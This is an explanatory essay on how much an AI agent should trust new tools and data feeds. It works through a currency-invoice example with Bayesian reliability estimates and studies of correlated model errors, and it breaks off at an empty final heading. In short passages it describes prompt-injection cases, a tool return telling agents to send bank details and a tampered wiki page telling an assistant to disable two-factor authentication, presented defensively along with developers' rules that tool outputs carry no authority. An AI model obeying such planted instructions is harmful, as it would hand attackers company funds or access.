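# How AI agents should weigh new tools and unproven data sources

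## What it means for an agent to trust a tool

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools and acting on what they return. A tool can be almost anything the agent calls for information or action, such as a search engine, a database, a sensor, a program that runs code, or another language model. Because tools sometimes return wrong results, the people who build and run agents have to decide how much an agent should rely on each one, which is hardest when the tool is new.

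A hypothetical company has an agent that pays its foreign invoices. For a year the agent has looked up exchange rates with one online service, and every month a bookkeeper has checked those rates against the bank's statements and found them right. Last week the company added a second service. Today an invoice for 40,000 euros comes in and the agent queries both. The old service returns 1.1650 dollars per euro, which makes the invoice $46,600, and the new one returns 1.2010, which makes it $48,040.

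A year of clean results favors the old service, but doesn't prove that it is right this time. Its feed might have frozen three days ago, just before the euro jumped. The new service might be quoting the price at which a bank sells euros to tourists, margin included, which is accurate but isn't the rate the agent asked for. Or the new service could be broken. Should the agent give the new service less weight because it is new? If so, how much less, and for how long?

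The old service is an *established* tool more because the bookkeeper checked its rates than because it has been in use for a long time. A service that ran for a year while nobody compared its rates with anything would have no track record, meaning no list of checked successes and failures. A *new* tool is one for which the agent and the company running it have little or no such record.

### How a tool reaches the agent

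A language model produces text, so other software has to carry out its tool calls. OpenAI (2025) describes the sequence in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. A message near the start of the conversation lists the available tools and explains what each one does and the syntax for calling it. The model writes a message addressed to one of them. The application runs the tool and appends the response to the conversation as a message labeled as coming from a tool. The model then runs again on the longer conversation, and the cycle repeats until it produces a message marked as the end of its turn. The content the tool sends back is called the *tool return*.

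In the invoice case, the new service might return `{"pair": "EUR/USD", "rate": 1.2010}`, and the old service would return the same fields with a different rate. OpenAI's format gives every message a role, some content and a few housekeeping fields, none of which records how often the tool has been right.

Developers can write a tool's description into their application by hand, but many now use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 and that OpenAI and Google adopted the following year. A tool's provider supplies a server program, and the agent's application connects to it and requests a list of tools. For each tool, the server sends a name, a plain-language description and a formal specification of the inputs. The application copies these into the model's context, the text the model works from. When the model calls a tool, the application forwards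 the call to the server and returns the result to the model. The server can also notify the application during a session that its list of tools has changed.

This makes adding a tool very easy, and it often takes only a line or two in a settings file. It also means the tool's description comes from the party offering it. The 2025 versions of the protocol let a server attach hints, for example that a tool only reads data, but they include no standard field for the tool's past accuracy.

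So the model that has to choose between 1.1650 and 1.2010 usually can't see that one service has been reliable for the past year. Training may have given it some general knowledge of famous tools like the Python interpreter and Wikipedia, because people write a great deal about them, but hardly anyone writes about one company's currency feed. The model doesn't learn from ordinary use either, because that use leaves its weights (the numbers that training sets) unchanged. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives this as one reason for having written policies, since the assistant "can only rely on what's observable in the current interaction".

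The model may also be newer than the tool. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a site that copies vendors' announcements, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in July 2026 and aims to retire it from chat on December 23, less than six months later. A company that keeps one exchange-rate service for a year may well use two or three models with it. The company then has a year's experience with the old service, but the model handling the invoice typically has no experience with either the old service or the new one.

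An operator can close this gap by storing checked results and inserting them into the model's context, but someone has to check them first. Ordinary server logs record how quickly a service answered and whether it reported an error, but not whether the rate was right.

### Whether a return is true and whether to obey it

"Trust" can mean believing the data a tool returns or following instructions in its output, and one can be justified without the other. Suppose the new service returns a rate of 1.2010, followed by an instruction for AI agents to submit the company's bank details at a certain web address in exchange for better terms. The rate may be accurate to the fourth decimal even if the instruction is an attempt at theft, and a rate returned without any instruction may still be wrong.

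Security researchers call planting such instructions *prompt injection*, and much of what developers write about "untrusted" tool outputs is about that danger. It matters a great deal, but defenses against it do little for accuracy. An agent immune to prompt injection could still overpay an invoice by $1,440. The main concern here is whether tool outputs are true. Whether an agent should obey instructions in them comes up only where the two questions overlap.

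The question of whether to believe a tool's output overlaps with the question of whether to obey it. A changed account number in a supplier's record is not an instruction, but it still redirects the money. In an example from OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, a user tells the assistant to follow the security procedures on the company's internal wiki. Attackers have altered the page to include directions to switch off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrative access. Because the user has explicitly given the page authority, a rule against obeying tool outputs would not help much. In OpenAI's model answer, the assistant should stop and ask for confirmation before changing anything because an IT department is unlikely to have written those directions. The assistant is judging whether the page is what it purports to be, which is much closer to judging whether a claim is true.

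### How returns go wrong

A *loud error* is a failure with a visible sign, such as a timeout, an error code or a message reading "service unavailable". Loud errors are easy to handle. The Model Context Protocol has a flag for them in its tool results, and an agent that receives the flag can retry, switch to another tool or report that it is stuck.

A *silent error* is a wrong, stale or incomplete result that arrives without an error message, so the call counts as successful at the protocol level. Every row of this table after the first describes a silent error.

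| Failure | What the invoice agent receives | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Loud error | An error code and no rate | The return itself |
| Plain wrong value | 1.2010 because of a bug, when the true rate is 1.1650 | Comparison with another source |
| Stale data | Last Friday's rate, with no date on it | A timestamp, or a rate that never moves |
| Partial data | Rates for 30 of the 40 currencies requested, with no notice of the gap | A count of what came back against what the agent requested |
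| Off-target data | A correct rate for tourists buying cash, or for Australian dollars | The service's documentation, or a test query with a known answer |
| Deliberate falsehood | A plausible rate that somebody chose in order to profit from it | Often only an independent source, since a careful forger has allowed for the obvious checks |

Newness probably does not raise all of these risks equally. Off-target returns are a likely problem with a new tool, because nobody at the company has yet learned which way round it quotes a currency pair or which time zone it uses for dates. Staleness is, if anything, more of a risk with old tools, whose feeds can keep running after their maintainers have left. This reasoning is based on how such services work, not on measurements, but it gives some reason to doubt that the same discount for novelty would suit every kind of error.

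Researchers began studying silent tool errors in language models fairly recently. In *Tools Fail* (2024), Sun and colleagues examined whether models notice when a tool fails silently, using a deliberately broken calculator and the software modules of a simulated household robot. They observed that most earlier work on tool use had treated choosing the right tool as the main difficulty. They also sorted failures by whether they start in the input the model passes to the tool, the tool itself, or the context the tool has to work with.

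Sorting errors by origin remains useful, even though the models of 2024 are long superseded, because it shows whether the agent or the tool was at fault. If an agent requests dollars per pound when it needs dollars per euro, the service can return the correct rate and the result will still be useless. An agent or engineer who records this as a failure of the service is blaming it for the agent's mistake. When a tool has only five or six recorded results, one such entry can greatly change how reliable it appears.

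### Relying too much and relying too little

The terms for misplaced reliance come from research on how people use machines. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley reviewed how pilots and other operators use automated aids. They called overreliance *misuse*, as when an operator stops monitoring a system that needs monitoring or defers to it when it is wrong. They called the neglect of a useful aid *disuse*, and traced much of it to frequent false alarms. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See described the goal as calibration, a match between a person's trust and what the automation can do.

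An agent trusts a tool to the extent that it acts on the tool's outputs without further checks. This definition doesn't require the agent to have attitudes or feelings. *Reliability* is the probability that a tool's output is correct for a given kind of request. It can vary between kinds of request, so a currency service may be excellent on euros and poor on Argentine pesos. *Overreliance* is accepting outputs more readily than the tool's reliability warrants. *Underreliance* is rejecting, ignoring or needlessly checking outputs that should be accepted.

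Overreliance and underreliance are faults in how an agent generally acts, so a single bad outcome does not prove either. Suppose a service is right 999 times in 1,000 and the agent uses it to show approximate prices on a web page. It is sensible for the agent to accept every price, and one wrong price in a thousand does not make that overreliance. If the agent instead calls the finance director before showing each price, it is underrelying on the service, even though it will eventually catch an error that way. If the agent used the same service for large payments, some checking might be worthwhile.

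This is why "be suspicious of new tools" is incomplete advice. It guards against overreliance but doesn't address the harm of trusting a tool too little. In the invoice case, the new service might have the correct rate. An agent that ignores it on principle wastes the money the company spent on a second opinion. The service also never builds a track record, unless somebody compares its unused answers with the bank's statements.

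The research on people offers useful concepts, but it would be rash to assume its numbers apply to language models. Human operators get tired, divide their attention among several jobs, and remember what happened last month. A language model has different weaknesses, and by default it doesn't remember earlier sessions.

### What developers ask of their models

Two leading developers have published how they want their models to behave, and both address tool results. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and behavior the company intends for Claude, classes tool results, search results and shared documents as "conversational inputs". When one copy of Claude delegates work to other copies, the reports they return are also conversational inputs. Anthropic says Claude should treat instructions in these inputs as information, not as commands it must follow. If a user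 shares an email containing instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them, but act on the guidance of the people it is working for.

Anthropic leaves more to judgment on questions of truth. Its example is that Claude might reasonably trust a "well-established programming tool" unless there is clear evidence of a fault, while showing appropriate skepticism toward low-quality or unreliable websites. Claude therefore needs evidence to doubt the established tool but starts out doubting the poor website. The second exchange-rate service fits neither description, and Anthropic does not state whether Claude should start by trusting or doubting a tool like that.

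Anthropic's constitution for Claude (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues) says that Anthropic may issue narrower guidelines, such as how to weight search results of differing reliability or handle particular tool integrations. Anthropic may use some of these mainly in training without publishing them broadly, so there may be relevant guidance that the public can't read. The constitution also says that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe, and it lists checking in more than necessary on simple agentic tasks among the habits Claude should avoid. An agent that queried every result from every new tool would be making that mistake.

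OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec ranks sources of instructions by authority, in what it calls the chain of command. Tool messages rank lowest and have no authority by default, and the document classes tool outputs as untrusted data. But OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for October 2025 describe a clarification that lets models treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority when that fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. For example, a coding assistant should normally follow the README file of the project it is working on.

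In such cases, OpenAI says the model should consider the tool call that produced the output, "its trust level", and how much the user knows about and controls the content. For example, an instruction file in the current project folder is likely more trustworthy than a stray text file in the downloads folder, and a random web page "should not be trusted at all". That last phrase makes sense only if it refers to authority. If it referred to truth, web search would be pointless, since it mostly involves reading unfamiliar pages.

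The 2025 text comes nearest to the exchange-rate problem in two other places. In its guidance on side effects, OpenAI wants the model to evaluate the trustworthiness of a tool, and of any endpoint or counterparty behind it, when considering a call. This guidance is mostly about what the call might do or give away, such as sending a social security number to an unknown site. OpenAI also recommends that developers tell the model enough about each tool for it to judge the tool's trustworthiness. This is sound advice, but it is hard to follow for a new tool because the developer may not know either. The most a developer can honestly write about the second service is that the company added it last week and has not yet checked it against anything. That would still be worth including, because otherwise the two currency tools would look identical to the model.

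On October 29, 2026, OpenAI replaced this text with a new version. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the change as a reorganization around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. In *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, the German journalist Patrick Cornelißen (2026) points to a new section on how models should handle memories, earlier conversations and context from tools. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) worked from a line-by-line comparison and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. According to Mowshowitz, the new guidance on context is that the model should use what it has about a user to adjust its answers, without overgeneralizing, overriding the details of a request or revealing private information. This guidance covers personal context and does not give a starting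 level of belief for an untried data feed.

Mowshowitz also noticed that the principle on controlling side effects has moved from the root level, which nobody can override, to the user level, where a user can explicitly set it aside. Mowshowitz regrets the move but reports an AI model's assessment that it changes nothing in practice. If it does change something, it would affect agents like the one paying invoices, where caution before an irreversible payment keeps a wrong rate from becoming a loss.

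Both companies present these documents as aims. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behavior might not always match the constitution, and OpenAI writes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, partly because training lags behind the text and partly because it cannot cover every situation. Finding out how often agents accept wrong results from tools requires experiments.

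Anthropic's statements of intent leave room for disagreement about how far an agent should trust the second exchange-rate service. On one reading, the agent should trust it nearly as much as the old one, because the company chose and connected it, and an agent should generally go along with its employer's reasonable decisions. Anthropic's comparison of an operator to a relatively trusted employer gives this reading some support. However, connecting a tool shows that the company wants the agent to use it, not necessarily that anyone tested it, and Anthropic classes material as a conversational input even when a trusted party supplies it. On the other reading, only "well-established" tools should be presumed accurate, and a week-old service doesn't yet qualify. But withholding that presumption is very different from presuming error, and the example includes no level of trust between the two.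 It also doesn't specify how many correct rates the new service would have to return before the agent could call it established.

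## How much weight a source without a record deserves

Probability theory can answer some questions that the developers' documents leave open. It turns an initial guess about an untried tool and a few checked results into a level of trust, and it shows how long a record must be before anyone can call the tool reliable. It also shows, perhaps surprisingly, that a tool's newness is often no reason in itself to trust it less.

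### Reliability as an unknown number

Nobody knows any tool's reliability, *r*, exactly. An operator's belief about *r* is a probability distribution over the values from 0 to 1, which is narrow for a tool with a long record and wide for a new one.

Statisticians usually describe such a belief with a *Beta distribution*, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, *a* and *b*. We can read *a* as a count of right answers and *b* as a count of wrong ones, some observed and some assumed in advance. The mean of the curve is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and the curve gets narrower as the counts grow. Each checked return adds 1 to *a* if it is right and 1 to *b* if it is wrong. This rule follows from Bayes' theorem if the results are independent and *r* stays the same. The belief before any results is the *prior*, and the belief after them is the *posterior*.

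Suppose the invoice company's old exchange-rate service has given 1,000 checked answers, of which 990 were right, a longer but slightly less accurate record than the bookkeeper's. Suppose also that both services began at Beta(9,1), as if each had already given nine right answers and one wrong one. The old service is now at Beta(999,11), with a mean of 0.989 and a standard deviation of 0.003. The new one is still at Beta(9,1), with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.09.

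Suppose the company pays a supplier early whenever the euro costs more than $1.18. The old service's rate of $1.1650 means it should not pay early, the new service's rate of $1.2010 means it should, and the agent has no other reason to favor either answer. The chance that the old service is right and the new one wrong is 0.989 × 0.10, or 0.0989. The chance of the reverse is 0.90 × 0.011, or 0.0099. Exactly one service must be right about whether to pay early, so the probability that it is the old one is 0.0989/(0.0989 + 0.0099), or about 0.91.

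Odds make this quicker. The old service's odds of being right are 999 to 11, or about 91 to 1, and the new one's are 9 to 1. Dividing one by the other gives roughly 10 to 1 in favor of the old service. The same division shows what happens as the new service builds a record:

| Checked results from the new service | Belief about it | Mean | Chance the old service is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
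| None | Beta(9,1) | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 30 right, 0 wrong | Beta(39,1) | 0.975 | 0.70 |
| 25 right, 5 wrong | Beta(34,6) | 0.85 | 0.94 |

After the new service has given thirty right answers in a row, the agent should still side with the old service when the two disagree, though that choice will be wrong three times in ten. If the new service has made five errors in thirty answers, it deserves less trust than it did on its first day.

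The calculation assumes that the two services err independently and that each is wrong as often when the true answer is yes as when it is no. A fraud detector that flags nearly every payment doesn't meet the second assumption. Its warnings mean little, and its rare all-clears are much stronger evidence. The agent needs two reliabilities for such a tool, one for each true answer. The calculation also assumes that yes and no were equally likely before either service answered. If market news had already made a rate above $1.18 ten times as likely as one below it, the news would cancel the old service's advantage and leave the two answers equally likely.

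### Where the starting estimate comes from

The best way to choose the 9 and the 1 in the Beta(9,1) prior is to look at the record of similar tools. Say the company has connected a couple of dozen data services and checked them all thoroughly, and their reliabilities averaged 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.09. A Beta curve with that mean and spread has *a* + *b* equal to 0.90 × 0.10/0.09² − 1, or about 10, which gives *a* = 9 and *b* = 1. If the old services had all landed between 0.89 and 0.91, the prior would count as much as hundreds of results, and a new service would hardly need a record of its own.

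People who build software agents that trade with strangers faced this problem long before language models. *Trust beyond reputation* (2011) describes StereoTrust, a method for estimating an agent's trust in an unknown partner from groups of similar partners. An agent with too little experience to form its own groups can borrow other agents' stereotypes, weighting each by how accurate it has been so far. *State of the art of Trust and Reputation Systems in E-Commerce Context* (Rahimi and El Bakkali, 2017), a survey of reputation systems, notes that newcomers can gain initial trust by belonging to a reputable group, which gives the group's members a reason to police each other. Similarly, if a vendor already has ten good feeds, that is a reason to give its eleventh some initial trust.

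There is no formula for choosing the right group, though. The new service is a commercial currency feed, a web service, and a tool the company added in a hurry last week, and those three groups could have quite different averages. Survivorship also biases the average if a company drops bad tools and counts only the ones still running, which leads it to trust newcomers too much.

When people have no reference class in mind, they often use Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of another success at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *s* successes in *n* trials. This amounts to starting at Beta(1,1), with a mean of one half. That is a strange place to start for a tool, because a source that is right half the time on a yes-or-no question carries no information. The agent would have to ignore the first answer even from a feed the company pays for. If that answer proved wrong, the estimate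 would drop to one third, and the agent would have to believe the opposite of the next answer. If the agent starts from Beta(9,1) instead, one error lowers the estimate from 0.9 to 0.82.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-Agent*, a system that keeps estimates of this kind for an agent's stored procedures, worked out when Laplace's starting point beats the raw success rate. Judged by squared error, it does so only if *r*(1 − *r*) is at least *n*/(8*n* + 4). For long records that means reliabilities between about 0.15 and 0.85, and most tools worth connecting are better than that. Their general formula also covers other priors. Here is the typical (root-mean-square) error of three estimates after just five checks:

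| Estimate after five checks | If *r* is really 0.95 | If *r* is really 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw success rate | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Laplace's rule | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Starting from Beta(9,1) | 0.05 | 0.28 |

The last column shows the effect of choosing a bad reference class. An agent that assumes a poor tool is as reliable as a typical one will be slow to notice that it isn't.

Another weakness of Beta(9,1) is that it allows only a 1 in 512 chance that the new service is wrong more than half the time, yet a service connected with its currency pairs reversed could be wrong every time. A more realistic prior might assign a 5 percent probability to the service being connected wrongly and never right, and keep Beta(9,1) for the other 95 percent. The mean is then 0.855, and a single correct answer rules out that case and raises the mean to 0.91.

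Hand-set priors are common in practice. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a search system that relies on manually configured reliability scores for sources, and suggests estimating them from large credibility datasets instead. A hand-set score may still be a fair guess, but like any other prior, it should be revised as results from the source are checked.

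### What uncertainty about a new tool adds

For a single return, only the mean of *r* matters, because the chance that the next answer is correct is the average of *r* over everything the agent thinks possible. A new service at Beta(9,1), which has a mean of 0.90, therefore deserves the same weight on the next question as an old one measured at 0.90 over 100,000 checks. Marking the new service down further for being unknown would count the same ignorance twice, since it already went into choosing 0.90 over something higher. If similar services had averaged 0.995, the odds that the new service is correct would be 199 to 1, and the agent should side with it from the first query whenever the two services disagree.

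Repeated readings from one source need a different calculation. Suppose the new service gives two yes readings. If *r* were known to be 0.90, each would multiply the odds by 9, for 81 to 1. Because *r* is uncertain, the agent has to compare the average of *r*² with the average of (1 − *r*)². For Beta(9,1) these are 90/110 and 2/110, so the odds are 45 to 1. The odds are lower than 81 to 1 because the two readings are not fully independent. If one is wrong, the service is probably less reliable than 0.90, so the other is more likely to be wrong too.

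Even 45 to 1 is too high unless the errors are independent once *r* is fixed. If the agent sends the same query twice and the service looks up the same stored value, the odds stay at 9 to 1.

The same effect shows up in batches. Suppose the agent takes ten rates from the new service for one payment run. It should expect one error whether *r* is known to be 0.90 or only has that mean. But the chance of four or more errors is 1.3 percent if *r* is known and 5.4 percent under Beta(9,1). The chance of no errors also rises, from 35 percent to 47 percent. Because a new tool's mistakes tend to come in clumps, a company that could absorb one bad payment but not four has a reason to limit how much it routes through a new tool at once.

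An uncertain estimate also changes more with each new result. One error lowers the estimate for the new service from 0.90 to 0.82, but lowers the estimate for the old one only from 0.9891 to 0.9881. Trying a new tool is therefore more informative than using an old one, which matters when deciding whether a check is worth doing.

### How long a record has to be

Operators who prefer a guarantee that doesn't depend on a prior can use a simple one for a tool whose record has no errors. If the tool's reliability were *R*, the chance of *n* correct results in a row would be *R* to the power *n*. Once that chance falls below 5 percent, the record supports a reliability of at least *R* at 95 percent confidence.

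| Reliability to support | Checks needed with no errors | Checks needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

A handy approximation for a clean record is 3 divided by the error rate one wants to rule out.

These are large numbers for most offices. A company that pays one foreign invoice a week and checks every rate has 52 clean results after a year, which is enough to support a claim of 94 percent reliability but no higher. Getting to 99 percent would take almost six years. Many tools that everybody regards as established don't meet this standard.

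A favorable prior reduces the number of clean checks needed, but it makes little difference when the reliability threshold is high. Starting from Beta(9,1), the probability that *r* exceeds 0.90 reaches 95 percent after 20 clean checks instead of 29. For a threshold of 0.99, it takes 290 instead of 299. An agent choosing between two conflicting answers should use the mean of *r*, which is 0.974 under the same prior after 29 clean results. Someone deciding whether to let payments go out unreviewed may care more about having 95 percent probability that *r* exceeds 0.90.

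All of this assumes that *r* stays constant for the length of the record, and over six years it probably won't. One remedy is to give results less weight as they age. Rahimi and El Bakkali describe a reputation system, BRS, that does this with ratings. If the company multiplied both counts by 0.99 before adding each new result, no record could ever count for more than 100 results. The old service's record would lose nine tenths of its weight. The service could also never again show 99 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence, which may be appropriate for a feed that might change next week.

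### Tools that return measurements

Every reading from a thermometer or a flow meter is off by some amount, so readings can't simply be sorted into right and wrong. The standard method is *inverse-variance weighting*, which gives each reading a weight of 1 divided by the variance (the squared standard deviation) of its error.

Suppose an agent runs a cold store with two temperature sensors. The old one has a typical error of 0.2°C and reads 4.0°C, and the new one has a typical error of 0.5°C and reads 5.0°C. Each reading is weighted by one divided by its squared error, which gives 1/0.04 = 25 for the old sensor and 1/0.25 = 4 for the new one. The best estimate is then (25 × 4.0 + 4 × 5.0)/29, or 4.14°C, with the new sensor getting 14 percent of the weight. That share is right if noise is the new sensor's only problem and both sensors are correct on average.

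Nobody has checked a new sensor for a constant offset, which it might have if it sits too close to the door, for example. If the agent thinks the sensor could be off by a constant amount, typically about 1°C, that adds 1.0 to the variance and cuts the new sensor's share of the weight to 3 percent. Taking a hundred readings wouldn't help much, because averaging reduces the noise but not the offset. Ten side-by-side comparisons with the old sensor would estimate the offset to within about 0.17°C and bring the new sensor's share back up to about 13 percent, assuming the old sensor is itself in the right place.

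Averaging works when readings have small errors around the true value, but the two exchange rates are too far apart for that. The midpoint of 1.1650 and 1.2010 is 1.1830, which neither service returned and which is probably wrong whichever service is working. When two readings differ by many times their usual errors, a source has broken, and the agent needs to find out which one.

### New for one kind of request

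A tool's record covers only the kinds of request that somebody checked, so an old tool can still be new for other kinds. If all 1,000 checks on the old service concerned euros, it has no record on Argentine pesos. Both services might reasonably start near Beta(9,1) on pesos, and if they disagreed, the agent would be at fifty-fifty between them.

Which of two sources is more reliable can depend on the kind of request, and a single average score for each would hide this. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) tested thirteen language-model agents on four sets of multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, an agent built on Microsoft's Phi-3.5 scored 63 percent and a "cautious" version of Meta's Llama 3.2 scored 46 percent. On TruthfulQA, which offers popular misconceptions as wrong answers, the Llama agent scored 58 percent and the Phi agent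 50 percent.

Keeping separate counts for every kind of request leaves little evidence for each. Thirty checks spread evenly over six currencies give only five per currency. A sensible compromise is to use the tool's overall record as the prior for each currency, then adjust the estimate with that currency's own results. The overall record should count for more when similar tools have varied little from one currency to another, so the agent again needs a reference class, this time to estimate that variation.

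### Tools that copy one another

Suppose the new service agrees with the old one. If their errors are independent, the odds that both are right are 91 × 9, or more than 800 to 1. But many data services resell other people's data. If there is a 10 percent chance that the new service is passing on the old one's answer to any given question, its agreement multiplies the odds by 0.91/0.19, or about 4.8, instead of by 9. If it copies half the time, the factor is 1.7. A disagreement keeps its full weight, because the service can't have been copying on that question.

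In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2015) studied stock and flight information on the web, two areas they had expected to be fairly clean. They found that sources often disagreed and that some were quite inaccurate. In *Integrating Conflicting Data*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava looked for copying by checking whether sources shared false values. Because a question has one right answer and usually many wrong ones, two honest sources will often agree on the truth but should seldom make the same mistake.

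When an agent's tools are language models, they can make the same errors without copying each other. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families label the logical relation between sentences, and compared their labels with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation), where *n* is the number of models, converts this into an effective number of independent votes. Nine models give 2.2, and adding more similarly correlated models can never raise the number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas independent voters of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

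Using models from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two responses. Ten judges made from five small open models had an error correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91 to 93 percent, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes. Mixing weak and strong models gave the most independence. However, independence doesn't replace accuracy, useful as it is, and the three strong models had the best majority vote on that test, at 93.3 percent against 91.5 for the mixed group. The equivalent number of independent votes describes how much averaging reduces random error, and Hossain and colleagues warn against using it to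 predict how often the majority will be right.

### What a surprising answer reveals about its source

The agent can also use what it knows about the euro to judge how reliable the services are.

Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* gives a simple model of a source whose reliability is unknown. The instrument is either reliable, and always reports the truth, or a randomizer, which gives a positive report with some fixed probability whatever the truth is. Suppose an agent is 90 percent sure that a new data service is reliable, and a randomizer would give a positive report half the time. The service then reports that the euro has lost a third of its value overnight, which the agent had thought 1 percent likely. A reliable service would report this only if it were true, so the chance that the service is reliable and makes this report is 0.90 × 0.01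 = 0.009. The chance that it is a randomizer and makes this report is 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05. The agent's confidence in the service therefore drops from 90 percent to about 15, while its belief in the crash rises from 1 percent to about 16.

If the service makes scattered errors on yes-or-no questions, the Beta model applies, and the same report lowers expected reliability much less, from 0.90 to 0.83. Which model fits depends on the fault. A reversed currency pair makes every answer wrong, so one absurd result is good grounds for dropping the tool until someone has looked at it. For occasional typing errors upstream, the smaller reduction is appropriate.

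The same thing happens when the two services disagree and nobody finds out which was right. The new one's expected reliability falls to 0.83, and the old one's barely changes. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensics, has a similar example with three equally credible witnesses to the color of a ball. After two of them agree, belief in each should be about 95 percent. If the third then contradicts them, belief in the first two should fall to 83 percent, and belief in the third should be 76 percent.

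This can go badly wrong. If the old feed froze on Friday and the new service is correct, then after three unresolved disagreements the agent's estimate for the new service is down to 0.70 and it sides with the old one at about 97 percent. Its confidence in the frozen feed has grown with every day the feed was wrong. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the old service's errors are independent from day to day, and a frozen feed repeats the same error until somebody restarts it. Checking the bank statement would show the agent that the old feed is wrong.

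A second opinion is usually more useful from a different tool than from the same one, but Bovens and Hartmann found exceptions. Consistent positive reports from one instrument make it less likely that the instrument is a randomizer, and this can outweigh the value of independence. In their model, it does so when a positive report is unlikely even if the fact is true. With a 20 percent chance of reliability and a randomizer that gives a positive report one time in five, two positive reports from one instrument give odds of 7.3 to 1, against 5.1 to 1 from two instruments. Tools that poor are unfit for running payments. The result also assumes that bad instruments report at random. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, showed that the usual argument for varied evidence holds again if unreliable sources are systematically biased instead, which is a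 better description of a frozen feed. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) objects that in both models a bad instrument delivers totally irrelevant information, whereas most faulty tools are somewhere between that and reliable.

### When nobody checks the answers

A tool's track record may be useless in practice, because hardly anyone checks what the tool returns, and the few checks that do happen are a biased sample. Suppose a service gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong. A bookkeeper checks 60 percent of the wrong answers, because they look odd, and 2 percent of the right ones. The resulting record has 30 errors and 19 successes, so a service that is 95 percent reliable appears to be right 39 percent of the time. The opposite mistake is to count every answer that nobody complained about as correct. If users complain about only five of the errors,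 the same service appears to be right 99.5 percent of the time.

If the company knows how likely each kind of answer was to be checked, it can correct the bias by dividing each count by that probability: 19/0.02 is 950 and 30/0.6 is 50. Checking a random sample is simpler. An operator can also test a source by asking questions whose answers it already knows. Bovens and Hartmann give the example of testing an archaeological dating technique on artifacts with dates chiseled into them. *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment* (2013) simulates 50 agents, each of which begins by repeatedly asking its neighbors about a fact that all of them know and builds a Beta estimate from the replies. Such tests are useful only to the extent that their questions resemble real requests.

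An agent can also estimate the reliability of three independent services without any checks, from how often they agree on yes-or-no questions. Two services agree when both are right or both are wrong, so twice their agreement rate, minus 1, equals (2*r*₁ − 1) × (2*r*₂ − 1), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are their reliabilities. Three services give three such equations, which can be solved for the three reliabilities. If A and B agree 89.2 percent of the time, A and C 79.4 percent, and B and C 74 percent, the reliabilities of A, B and C are 0.99, 0.90 and 0.80. The invoice company can't do this with two services, because one agreement rate can't show which of them is better. Even with three, the solution assumes that the services are mostly right, because three services that were mostly wrong could produce the same rates.

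Dawid and Skene published the general method in 1979. It starts from something like a majority vote, scores each source against the result, recomputes the answers giving more weight to better-scoring sources, and repeats until nothing changes. Later work on conflicting web sources, called *truth discovery*, uses many variants of this loop.

The equations fail when one source copies another. If C in the example above were replaced by a service that resells B's data, B and C would always agree, and A would agree with each of them 89.2 percent of the time. The equations would then put the accuracy of B and C at 1.00 and that of A at 0.89, ranking A last, although A's true accuracy is 0.99 and B's is 0.90.

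Berti-Equille saw this happen with real models. Six of the thirteen agents ran on Llama 3.2 and were the least accurate on MMLU, scoring 43 to 49 percent. Because they agreed with one another, the Dawid–Skene method ranked them as the most reliable. The method's answers were right 50 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for a plain majority vote. The same code beat the majority vote on simulated agents with independent errors, so the shared errors caused the poor result.

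Her remedy is to shrink each agent's vote according to how many others share its base model or usually give the same answers, so that a bloc counts as about one vote. On MMLU this raised accuracy to about 72 percent and put the agents in nearly the right order. But it underweights good votes when the biggest bloc is also the most accurate. In many smaller random groups of agents on MMLU, discounting by base model beat the majority vote 98 percent of the time when the largest bloc wasn't the most accurate, and lost 84 percent of the time when it was. She tried two statistics for telling these cases apart without known answers, and neither worked.

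Kohli found that Dawid–Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the real panel and an independent one, even with access to the correct answers. *AGORA* (2026) presents a more refined way to combine model judges, but warns that an aggregate learned from the judges alone inherits any biases they all share. Similarly, if every exchange-rate service takes its data from one faulty exchange, an agent can't detect the fault by checking whether the services agree.

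A few checked answers help more than any of this. With 20 labeled questions, Berti-Equille could pick the best single agent, which scored about 80 percent on MMLU, compared with 71 percent for her label-free method on the same questions. Twenty questions sufficed because the agents' scores ranged from 43 to 83 percent. That many checks would not be enough to distinguish a service that is right 99 percent of the time from one that is right 97 percent of the time, and supporting 99 percent reliability for either would take 299 checks without an error.

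## When to check a new tool, try it or wait

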